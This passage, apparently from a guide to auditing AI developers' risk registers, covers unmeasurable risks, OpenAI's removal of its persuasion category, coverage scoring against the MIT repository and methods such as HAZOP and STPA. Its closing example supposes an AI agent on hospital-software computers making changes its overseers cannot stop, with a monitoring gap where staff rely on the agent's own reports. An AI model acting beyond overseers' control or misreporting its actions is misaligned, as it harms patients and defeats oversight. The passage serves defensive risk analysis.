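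The second premise is also flawed, because people can be blamed for leaving a risk out. A manager who records every conceivable danger can say afterwards that the company was warned. People recorded too much in the defensive reports on money laundering, and the roughly 100 pages of risks in Anthropic's stock market filing probably reflect a similar incentive, since investors can sue a company over a risk it failed to disclose. Fear of blame can lengthen or shorten a list, depending on whether the organization punishes omissions or warnings that nobody acted on. In both cases the entries will tend to be vague, because a vague entry gives its author some protection against a charge of omission without committing anybody to act.

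### What seven banks did with risks they couldn't measure

The most detailed test of the conclusion comes from banking. For *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) conducted 75 interviews at two large banks, which she calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and watched their risk staff at work. She then conducted 53 more interviews at five other institutions.

At Fraser Bank, risk officers judged their progress by how much of the bank's risk their models covered. They considered a risk controllable if they could measure it and a market existed for trading or insuring it, so they classed market and credit risks as controllable and strategic and legal risks as uncontrollable.

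The chief risk officer at Bank A limited his models to groups of loans that were similar enough to have stable statistics. He left scenarios in which the whole environment changed to the chief executive and the board. Bank B's risk staff likewise kept their models apart from strategy. Both banks lost heavily in the financial crisis, and their risk officers could use this separation to deflect criticism. Bank B's director of risk methodologies said he had not suggested the decisions that might have limited the losses, "because it's not my job".

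These two banks fit the theory of secondary risk management well, although their officers were also sincerely enthusiastic about models. Goethebank does not fit it, because its risk officers treated model results as rough trends and reported to the board on dangers that nobody could quantify. In the group's insurance business, meeting schedules allowed 15 to 30 minutes for quantitative analyses and 45 to 90 minutes for special issues that people discussed from experience. Mikes classed two of the other banks with Goethebank.

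Three of the seven banks took account of risks they couldn't measure, and Mikes concluded that the spread of measurement, which Power had feared, depends on an organization's culture. Power's later view is also less sweeping. In *Artefacts of risk management*, he described staff as sometimes resisting the logic of auditability and sometimes succumbing to it. Mikes compared how the banks divided the work but didn't count the hazards missing from their registers.

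Quantifying an unwelcome estimate doesn't necessarily protect it either. When Fraser Bank's analysts proposed a method that would have attributed much more risk to its fastest-growing unit, the unit attacked the method and the motives of the analyst in charge. He and his team left after a two-year dispute. The bank then adopted, by unanimous vote, a more conventional method that required no radical change for any unit.

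A company's tools can also keep risks off the register. In the Danish signalling programme, Themsen found that staff systematically excluded some uncertainties that people thought relevant. He calls the accepted uncertainties "pure" risks and the excluded ones "impure", and attributes the difference to the technical tools, which limited what could count as a risk. *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies* (2018), which he wrote with Peter Skærbæk, adds that risk consultants helped draw this boundary and that the exclusions led to a false sense of security about the project's objectives.

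If a register's entry form requires a probability and a cost, a risk that can't be given either one can't be entered, even in a company where nobody fears blame. The company could fix the form in a week, but fear of blame may last for years, so an auditor needs to find out which one is keeping risks off the register.

Registers and risk maps (charts that plot risks by likelihood and impact) can also help organisations cooperate. *Performing risk and the project* (Jordan, Jørgensen and Mitterhofer, 2013) studied cooperation between firms in Norway's oil industry and described risk maps as "mediating instruments". If firms use a map to keep a partnership together, an entry that alarms a partner can strain the partnership even when the entry is correct.

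### Four filters in AI developers' documents

Andrew Maynard, who studies how organizations deal with risks from new technologies, found a similar pattern in AI. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), he compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identified four filters that determine which risks remain in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

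Comparing chemical weapons with political persuasion shows how a register could come to favour risks that are easy to measure and defend. A developer can test whether a model answers questions about nerve agents, but it would struggle to measure how far the model shifts a country's opinions. A chemical attack has a death toll, while manipulation may harm millions of people slightly. Outsiders can check whether the developer ran its nerve agent test before a release, but a commitment to watch for manipulation gives them less to check. The developer also loses few customers by blocking questions about nerve agents, whereas limiting persuasive writing would annoy customers who use the model for advertising.

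Maynard calls the risks that these filters leave out "orphan risks". He uses "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

Maynard's evidence consists of public documents, so it can't show what the companies' internal registers contain. The paper is a preprint, and he wrote it by reworking a draft from Claude Fable 5, a model made by one of the four companies he compares.

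### OpenAI's persuasion category

Maynard's main case is a risk that OpenAI dropped from its public list and later restored under another name.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy and persuasion (models convincing people to change their beliefs). Persuasion had its own scale from low to critical, like the other three.

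The second version, in April 2025, removed persuasion. OpenAI said persuasion risks did not fit a framework for preventing severe harms. It now counted a harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. It said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that these measures were real but points out that they had no published thresholds or responses fixed in advance. Outsiders also lost the dated public versions that would have let them track changes to the company's commitments.

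In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in response to California's law and the EU's AI Act. One of its categories is harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. Maynard considers this largely the same category as persuasion, under a somewhat narrower name. OpenAI describes its work on harmful manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks.

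Maynard saw little evidence that the danger from manipulation had suddenly grown in the intervening year, and attributes the category's return to regulators. The EU is a more likely cause than California, whose definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, makes manipulation one of four compulsory risks.

The removal has an innocent explanation. OpenAI adopted a minimum level of severity and applied it, and nobody has shown that a persuasive model has killed thousands of people. But the minimum was so high that a manipulation campaign that caused a run on a country's banks and cost $50 billion would have fallen below it, despite costing 50 times the $1 billion in California's law. There is also no agreed way to express a stolen election in deaths or dollars, so a minimum stated in those units excludes some harms, however serious,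 because nobody can measure them.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal register could check whether persuasion stayed on it between April 2025 and May 2026. If it stayed and had an owner and regular reviews, the company changed only what it promised in public. If the entry disappeared at about the same time as the public category, the company may have stopped managing the risk as closely.

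Google DeepMind's framework included manipulation in 2025, according to METR. But Anthropic excluded very persuasive models from its framework that year because it didn't understand the ability well enough, so it left the risk out almost entirely because it was hard to measure.

### The developers' case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out the developers' reasons. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers frontier safety frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

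| Feature | What the Forum means | A risk that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | The model adds danger beyond existing tools such as search engines | Advice that is already in any library |
| Severity and scale | Severe harm to many people, or damage of tens of billions of dollars | A fraud that costs $10 million |
| Credibility | A credible pathway leads to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely | A disaster for which nobody can describe a mechanism |
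| Velocity and irreversibility | The impact could be instantaneous or impossible to reverse | A slow harm that a later law could repair |

The examples of failure are illustrations and don't come from the Forum.

The Forum mainly argues that a framework adds a layer of scrutiny. Many developers also have broader risk policies, and they reserve the framework for dangers that could justify stopping a release or even halting development. A company couldn't seriously commit to that for 50 risks. The Forum adds that governments in different countries generally acknowledge the risks on the short list, whereas views on other AI risks may vary with culture. Its members' frameworks all cover at least two of three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour.

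Being hard to measure doesn't always keep a risk off the list, which counts against a simple version of Maynard's argument. Developers included the third domain, autonomous behaviour, even though the Forum describes it as "entirely novel" and without established methods of assessment.

The Forum also explicitly allows for unlikely events, but it wants developers to avoid "becoming overly speculative" and doesn't specify how much speculation is too much. An unprecedented hazard will usually look speculative until somebody has studied it, and a company may not pay for the study until the hazard is on the list. A register can avoid this problem more easily than a framework, because it can list a hazard with a low confidence rating and no commitment to stop a release.

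Under the marginal risk criterion, five developers that release equally dangerous models can each say that their own model adds little risk beyond the other four. The Forum acknowledges that judging a model against its competitors can allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in the level of danger that everyone accepts. An auditor should check whether an entry's score fell because the hazard became smaller or because competitors' models became just as dangerous.

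A lack of numbers is a poor reason to leave a risk off a register. AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford University, held a meeting on risk tiers, and one conclusion was to estimate the numbers where modelling is possible and use systematic qualitative modelling where it isn't (AIGI, 2025). For the laboratory robots, this could mean writing out each step from a customer's request to a release, with a biologist's reasons for thinking each step easy or hard.

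### Complaints from both directions

Critics of risk lists complain that everyday operational risks crowd out catastrophic ones, as they did in the register for BP's Macondo well. Another complaint, which seems to contradict the first, is that AI developers focus so much on catastrophes that they neglect harms spread thinly across society.

Maynard and civil rights advocates both make the second complaint. In a September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

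Both complaints can be true because they concern different documents. An internal register accumulates frequent events for which the company has data, and many companies rank risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, which pushes rare events down the list. A frontier safety framework sets a minimum severity, which excludes the frequent events. Both documents can miss the same hazard. For example, the register might record the robots' pathogen only as lost working days, while the framework covers customers who ask for help with a weapon and doesn't mention accidents.

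The boundary between catastrophic and diffuse harm is also less clear than the two lists suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, including slow ones such as inequality. It was a Delphi study, so the experts answered in several rounds and could revise their views after seeing the group's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, even in a scenario where organizations and governments take cost-effective precautions, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks. They put it above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and also for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

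These estimates are opinions about events with no historical record, so nobody can tell whether 10% is closer to the truth than 1%. They show that many specialists would not accept a three-domain list as a full account of catastrophic AI risk. A developer can reasonably reply that its framework was never meant to be a full account and that its other policies cover the remaining risks. Outsiders have to take this on trust, but an auditor can ask to see those policies and check that each excluded risk has an owner, a control and a review date.

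### Tests for crowding out

An auditor can start with the mix of entries. Suppose a company's search produced 60 candidate hazards, 40 with some data on likelihood and 20 without. The final register includes 36 of the 40 but only 8 of the 20. Overall, 44 of the 60 candidates survived, so if data made no difference, about 15 of the 20 should have survived:

20 × 44/60 ≈ 14.7

The difference between 15 and 8 is too large to be luck, but it doesn't prove that anyone was avoiding blame, because hazards without data may also be less credible on average. The auditor should read the company's reasons for rejecting the 12 missing hazards. If most of them amount to "we can't quantify this", the company is filtering hazards by whether it can measure them, regardless of its official policy.

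The auditor can also use agendas and minutes to compare how much time committees spend on each kind of risk. Goethebank's schedules show that this is possible. A register may have ten well-written entries on unprecedented hazards that no committee has discussed for a year.

Deleted and merged entries need a separate check because they leave no trace in the current register. The auditor compares saved versions, lists every missing entry and asks who removed it, when and why. A merger is acceptable if the same evidence, controls and owner cover both hazards. If the company says it moved an entry to another policy, as OpenAI did with persuasion, the auditor should look in that policy for a threshold and a planned response. The auditor can also check whether a test or monitoring team lost its budget soon after the entry was removed.

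Interviews can reveal risks that people never proposed. The four reasons Kutsch and Hall identified are a useful guide. The remarks in this table are invented.

| Reason for ignoring a known risk | What a member of staff might say | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | "That's a lab safety matter, not AI" | Whether the other team has an entry for it |
| No agreement that it is real | "The experts couldn't agree" | Whether anyone recorded both views |
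| Taboo | "You don't raise that just before a launch" | Whether fewer new entries appear before launches |
| Fiction | "We'll deal with it if it happens" | Whether a response plan exists |

Auditors should hold these conversations with one person at a time and without managers in the room. The answers can also help show whether staff leave a hazard out of the register because they are afraid or because the form has no place for it. If they discuss the hazard freely in memos but can't fit it into the form, the form is probably at fault. If they mention it only in private, they may be afraid of the consequences.

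The last test is to compare drafts before and after legal review. The auditor marks each change that made an entry less specific, such as replacing a named hazard with "incident" or deleting a note that a test was missing. Some legal edits improve an entry by removing a claim that the evidence doesn't support. To check whether an edit hid the risk, the auditor can give the final wording to a specialist who hasn't seen the drafts and ask what test or control it calls for. If the draft described a pathogen risk, but the specialist reads "third-party integration risk" and suggests checking a supplier's passwords, the final wording no longer identifies the hazard.

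The company may refuse to hand over the drafts because, in many countries, showing them to someone else can weaken the legal protection for confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. The auditor can still ask the biologist what the first version said and compare the answer with the register. If the company also forbids that conversation, the auditor should tell the board that no independent person could check what the legal review removed.

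## Comparing a developer's risk list with external AI risk repositories

An auditor who can't see a company's drafts or memos can still compare its register with a list the company didn't write. AI risk repositories are public collections of risks from many sources, sorted into categories, so an auditor can check which categories the register covers and report the percentage covered. But that percentage depends on which repository the auditor uses and how finely it divides risks into categories.

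### The available lists

The broadest of these lists comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They had found that people used the same word for different AI problems, or described one problem in different words, which made it hard to coordinate a response.

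The repository sorts each risk by domain and by cause. Its domain taxonomy divides seven domains, such as misinformation, into 24 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* An auditor would normally use the subdomains as categories. VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* describes the causal taxonomy, which records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment.

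Other lists have narrower purposes. AIR 2024 has 314 risk categories that researchers took from government regulations and AI companies' policies, so that people could compare the policies and test models against them. Any of these categories missing from a developer's register is a risk that a regulator or competitor has already named. IBM's AI Risk Atlas is for organizations that build or use AI systems, and it groups many of its risks by where they arise, such as in the training data or the output.

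The 2024 generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 12 risks and suggests actions against them. One of the risks is that AI could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But NIST limited the list to risks with some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so the profile is a poor choice for an auditor looking for unprecedented hazards.

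Incident databases record harm that has already happened. Contributors send news reports to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors review them and group them by incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a tool for comparing incidents by risk domain, severity and the developer allegedly involved. If a developer's register omits a kind of harm that other companies' models have repeatedly caused, the developer can't call that harm speculative.

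Ziosi and colleagues note that there are also taxonomies for particular uses, such as chatbots, mental health and deepfakes. If a company sells a companionship app, auditors should compare its risk list with a specialist taxonomy as well as a general one.

Checking a developer's risk list against one framework is rarely enough. In 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework reviewed for the first version of the MIT repository missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks reviewed. An auditor of a frontier developer could use the MIT repository as the main list and add any list the company has promised to follow, such as the appendix of risk sources in the EU's Code of Practice.

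### Making the comparison

**1. Scope and version.** The auditor records which models, products and internal uses the comparison covers, and saves dated copies of the register and the reference list. The MIT repository had more than 700 risks at its release in 2024. By December 2025 it had over 1,600 from 65 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and the new material included papers on AI agents. A company that compared its register only with the first version may be missing risks added since then.

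**2. Mapping entries to categories.** The auditor reads each entry in full, because a heading can be much broader than the scenario behind it, as at BP's Macondo well. Some entries will fit several categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Before starting, the auditor needs a rule for these cases, such as counting an entry under every category whose definition it clearly meets.

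The auditor should also record the cause of each risk. The developer with the laboratory robots has an entry for customers who ask its model how to make a pathogen. The causal taxonomy would class that risk as human-caused, intentional and post-deployment, whereas an accidental release by the model would be AI-caused and unintentional. The register has no entry for accidents. An auditor who sorts only by domain could miss this gap because the customer entry already covers pathogens, but one who also sorts by cause would see it.

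Entries that fit no category go on a separate list. They may be hazards the company noticed but the repository's compilers missed, so forcing them into the nearest category would lose useful information.

**3. Have two people code independently.** At least one of them should have had no part in writing the register. Suppose the first coder marks 18 of the 24 categories as covered and the second marks 16, with 15 in common. They also agree that five categories are not covered, so they agree on 20 of the 24, or 83%. But two people who each mark most categories as covered will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

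κ = (0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.6

Here 0.58 is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Until the coders settle the four disputed categories, coverage could be from 15 of 24 (63%) to 19 of 24 (79%). The auditor should keep both sets of original answers, since a dispute often means that an entry is too vague.

A language model can help with a long register, but it shouldn't replace both people. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on risks that MIT's researchers had already sorted into the seven domains. Its choice matched theirs 83% of the time. The paper didn't count every mismatch as an error, because one risk can belong in several domains. Choosing among 24 categories would probably be harder for the model than choosing among seven.

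**4. Record the reason for every exclusion.** The company may have left out a category because it doesn't sell that kind of product, because another policy covers the risk, or because it considers the risk somebody else's job. The auditor checks each reason against evidence, such as the list of tools that models can use, and takes particular care with the last. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. General-purpose AI developers had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all of them. The ratings aren't binding, but a developer that disclaims responsibility for a risk should be able to explain why it disagrees with them.

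**5. The auditor follows up the gaps**, starting with those that could involve the most harm, and looks for traces of each hazard in test reports, budgets and memos. If the company never considered a hazard within the agreed scope, the auditor has the basis for a finding. If the company considered the hazard and rejected it, the auditor reviews the evidence and the date of the decision.

### How 75% coverage can become 33%

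Suppose the coders settle on 18 covered categories. The register in the table is invented.

| MIT domain | Categories covered | Categories missing |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | None |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities | None |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality | None |
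| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; fraud and scams | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | Power centralization; competitive dynamics; governance failure |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities |

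Coverage is 18 out of 24, or 75%, which sounds respectable. But this calculation treats toxic content and weapons as equally important. To take severity into account, the auditor gives each category a weight and divides the total weight of the covered categories by the total weight of all 24:

coverage = weight of covered categories / weight of all categories

For example, if the six missing categories each have a weight of 10, six of the covered categories each have a weight of 3, and the other twelve covered categories each have a weight of 1, the covered categories account for 30 of the total weight of 90. Coverage is then 33%.

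The size of the categories also changes the result. The next table uses the same register throughout.

| Method of counting | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 categories with equal weights | 18/24 | 75% |
| Seven domains, each covered if it has any entry | 7/7 | 100% |
| Average of the coverage within each domain | (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1 + 1/2 + 2/3)/7 | 83% |
| "Weapons and cyberattacks" split into five categories | 18/28 | 64% |
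| "Unfair discrimination" split into five categories | 22/28 | 79% |
| 24 categories with weights of 1, 3 and 10 | 30/90 | 33% |

A company could raise its score by splitting the categories it covers and merging the ones it doesn't. Even without manipulation, weighting every category equally gives MIT's socioeconomic domain (six categories) three times the influence of its misinformation domain (two categories), though nobody chose that ratio to reflect their importance.

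Severity weights can keep the score the same when a category is split, as long as the auditor divides the category's weight among its parts. If "weapons and cyberattacks" has a weight of 10, each of its five parts gets 2, and coverage stays at 33%. The auditor should set the weights before mapping the register and report the unweighted figure too. A list of the missing categories is more useful than either figure, because a board can't act on "33%" without knowing that the register has no entry for weapons and cyberattacks.

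### Weights from a panel of experts

The Delphi study of 272 experts is one possible source of weights, because it used the MIT repository's 24 categories. The experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they said they knew about. In the first round, in September 2025, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They could revise these figures in October and November after reading one another's anonymous reasons, and 214 completed all three rounds.

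The study defined five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm and counted harm at the highest level as a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts considered one scenario in which companies and governments carried on as they were and another in which they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the estimated probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

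| Risk | No extra precautions (95% interval) | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Without extra precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%.

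The invented register does better with these weights than with the previous ones. The six missing categories include four from the table, plus misalignment at about 17% and governance failure at about 14%, which makes a total weight of about 108. Among the 18 covered categories, false information has a weight of 12.8, eleven others have at least 10 each, and the last six have at least 5 each. Their total weight is therefore at least 153:

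coverage ≥ 153 / (153 + 108) ≈ 59%

The invented severity weights could reduce the 75% to 33%, but the experts' weights could reduce it to no less than about 59%. The invented weights differed by a factor of ten, while the experts' probabilities range only from about 5% to a little over 20%. The experts' weights also measure the chance of crossing a threshold, so a disaster that kills two million people counts the same as one that kills everybody. An auditor mainly concerned with extreme outcomes would need weights that increase more sharply with severity.

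The thresholds for deaths and financial loss also aren't equivalent. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally catastrophic implies a value of $100,000 per life, far less than rich countries usually use when they assess safety rules. A risk can therefore count as catastrophic more easily through financial loss than through deaths, which may partly explain why inequality and environmental harm still had probabilities above 10% even with precautions.

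Some of the weights are based on few opinions. Only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. Experts in a subject may also worry about it more than other people do. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity but eighth when everyone on the panel chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, so an auditor could defend either ranking as the panel's view.

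AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, needs to be considered separately because the severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns against taking the low ratings to mean that the risk is unimportant.

The Delphi weights are therefore useful mainly as a check. If a register's coverage falls sharply under both the auditor's weights and the panel's, the company can't blame the drop on the auditor's opinions. If coverage falls under only one set, the auditor should report both results and explain the difference.

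### What developers put on their own lists

Frontier developers keep their internal risk registers private, but thousands of smaller developers publicly describe their models' risks. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card is a short document describing a model, its uses and its limitations. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section related to risk, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the developer had not filled in the standard template.

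GPT-4o extracted the risks from the remaining cards. Rao and colleagues removed duplicates, first with software and then by hand, leaving 2,863 distinct risks. They compared what developers wrote with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

Developers wrote mostly about problems they could see in the model. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks they mentioned, and technical failures and limitations made up 37%, compared with 27% and 24% of incidents. They wrote much less about the other five domains. Some of their warnings were very specific, such as one about poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens (the small pieces a language model divides text into).

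| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human–computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Misuse accounted for more than 20% of incidents but only 4% of the risks developers mentioned. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers find misuse hard to anticipate because it depends on other people's behaviour. If the engineers who built a model also write its risk register, an auditor should look first for missing entries on how customers and criminals might misuse the model.

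The percentages are less precise than they look. For this comparison, Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 risk mentions, so a warning repeated on hundreds of cards counted hundreds of times. Most of the cards also describe models far less capable than those of frontier developers, which have teams working on misuse.

The incident column would be a poor source of weights for catastrophic risks. The database depends on news reports, which favour sudden, visible harm. Rao and colleagues cite this bias to defend researchers' attention to socioeconomic harm, which builds up slowly and is hard to trace. An unprecedented hazard by definition makes up 0% of incidents, so weighting by incidents would give it no weight.

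### False completeness

In their 2023 review of risk assessment techniques in other safety-critical industries, Koessler and Schuett warned about a misleading sense of completeness. The warning also applies to AI risk repositories, because people who have filled every category tend to stop looking for other risks.

Rao and colleagues also sorted the risks from model cards using an older Google DeepMind taxonomy, which had no category for the technical failures of AI systems. No gap appeared in the results because risks that fit no category went into "representation and toxicity", which grew to over 62% of the total. Someone who looked only at the finished chart would have seen every risk assigned to a category and might have concluded that developers cared about little except offensive output.

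MIT's researchers built their domain taxonomy by extending DeepMind's and adding the category it lacked. This improved the taxonomy, but it also means the two lists are not independent. The 74 frameworks behind the repository are not independent either, because people who write about AI risk read and cite one another. Forty frameworks that mention a hazard may be repeating one original argument, and a hazard may be absent from all 74 because their writers shared a blind spot.

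Repositories also contain only published risks, so they lag behind developers, who may connect a new tool to a model in an afternoon. The first version of MIT's taxonomy had 23 categories, and a later version added multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. In 2024, a register could have covered all 23 categories without an entry on multi-agent risks.

Broad categories hide gaps too. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an ordinary chatbot. A company whose only entry in this category is phishing emails could claim to cover it despite having nothing on biological weapons. The auditor can reject this claim because phishing and biological weapons need different evidence, controls and owners.

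A developer can also score 100% under any weights by copying all 24 categories into its register. Copying is common in model cards. Of the roughly 9,700 cards with real information about risks, only 2,672 had text that did not duplicate another card's. Some of this is reasonable, because a developer who slightly modifies a model inherits most of its risks. But copied text doesn't show that anybody considered what the modification had changed.

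These objections are good reasons to distrust a high score, but a low score still needs explaining. If a published list names a hazard that the register doesn't, the company must have missed it, rejected it or put it somewhere else, and the auditor can ask which. The company can't justify leaving out biological weapons, for example, by saying that the MIT repository may have left out other hazards.

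The auditor should therefore report a good result in narrow terms, such as "On 1 June, the register had at least one entry for each of the 24 categories in the March 2026 version of the MIT repository." This wording does not imply that the register covers hazards outside the repository or that its entries are good.

To find out whether the company copied its entries, the auditor can pick five and ask each risk's owner which of the company's models the risk applies to, what evidence supports the score and what has changed since the last review. An owner who has worked on the risk should be able to answer easily. If the owners can't answer, the auditor should treat the categories those entries cover as gaps and recalculate the coverage.

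## Finding unprecedented hazards and proving that the search took place

A company has to examine its own systems to find hazards that nobody has published, because comparing its register with published lists can't reveal them. Engineers can examine a system with several methods that don't depend on records of past accidents.

Such methods can work because an unprecedented event often has parts that have happened before. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories, machines have carried out mistaken instructions, and language models have made confident errors. At the developer whose model runs laboratory robots overnight, only the combination is new. Searching incident reports for that combination would turn up nothing, but someone who went through the robots' work step by step might find it in an afternoon. Ziosi and colleagues still consider systematically identifying unprecedented events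 an open problem for frontier AI, so an auditor shouldn't expect any single method to be enough.

### Guidewords

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways a system could depart from its design. The team divides the system into parts and agrees what each part is supposed to do. It then applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to features of each part, like time or amount, and records the possible causes, consequences and controls.

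Suppose the team reaches the stage at which the robots grow a sample and sterilize the waste.

| Guideword | Departure from the design | Hazard the team might record |
|---|---|---|
| No | The robots don't sterilize the waste | Live organisms leave the laboratory |
| Less | They sterilize it too briefly | Some organisms survive |
| More | They run more experiments than anyone planned | Waste builds up faster than the equipment can treat it |
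| Other than | They grow a different organism from the one a scientist approved | The containment is too weak for it |

Several of these rows lead to the accidental release missing from the register, and the team could write them without knowing of any earlier case.

The method is thorough because it is repetitive. A system with 20 parts, five features for each part and seven guidewords produces 700 questions:

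20 × 5 × 7 = 700

At two minutes each, they would take more than 23 hours. The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), a guided brainstorm, is usually quicker. The team combines prompts such as "timing" and "amount" with questions such as "What if the robots receive the same instruction twice?" The result depends more on who takes part.

HAZOP needs a clear statement of what each part is for, which is easy to write for a sterilizer but hard for a general-purpose model that answers whatever people ask. Ziosi and colleagues warn that methods engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems are hard to apply to frontier models. A developer will probably get more from HAZOP by applying the guidewords to the robots, permissions and approval steps around the model rather than to the model itself.

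### Working backwards from an outcome

A team can also start from the harm and ask what could produce it. In a fishbone diagram, the outcome is the head and the possible causes are the bones. For the laboratory, the head could be "a person outside the building becomes infected", with bones for equipment, staff, instructions and suppliers. The outcome can be one that nobody has seen before, as long as someone thinks of it. The headings on the bones also limit what people notice, as the missing branches did in the car experiments.

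Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett found the fishbone diagram useful for highly uncertain AI risks but poorly suited to risks such as competitive dynamics. If five developers each shorten their safety tests because the other four have done so, the cause is a feedback loop, which is hard to draw as a single branch of the diagram.

In a premortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed badly, and each writes down why. Because everyone has to predict failure, this could help people who, like one of Kutsch and Hall's interviewees, don't want to be the "doomsayer" on an exciting project.

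Premortems have less experimental support than their reputation suggests. In a premortem, people look back from the future and treat the outcome as certain. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested the effects of these two things separately. Certainty led people to give longer explanations with more concrete events, while the change in time perspective did little by itself. The popular claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes goes back to this work, but the experiment didn't measure whether people's explanations were correct.

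In a 2010 paper, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared premortems with other ways of criticizing a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence may be useful before a model's release, but a team can lose confidence in a plan without finding a hazard to add to the register.

### STPA and an agent on a company's computers

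HAZOP and fishbone diagrams mostly lead people to failures such as a broken part or a mistaken instruction. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines keep a system within safe limits by giving commands and receiving feedback. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) suggests STPA for risks that arise through feedback loops and interactions.

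Suppose a company runs the software that several hospitals use to schedule operations. It gives an AI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, access to its computers to install updates and change settings. A security team watches the agent and can cut off its access. The analysis has four steps.

**1. Losses and hazards.** *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which explains STPA for AI systems, defines a loss as a case in which something a stakeholder values is disregarded or violated. Here the losses include harm to patients and the exposure of their records. One hazard that could lead to these losses is the agent making changes the company can't stop in time.

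**2. The control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The agent controls the computers, the security team controls the agent, and managers control the team by setting its rules and staffing. The diagram also shows the feedback that goes back up, such as logs and alerts. Drawing it can immediately reveal a gap, such as a team that learns about changes only from the agent's own reports and so has no independent way to find out what the agent did.

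**3. Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts ask how giving it or not giving it could create a hazard. The table covers one example, the command to cut off the agent's access.

| Type | Unsafe action |
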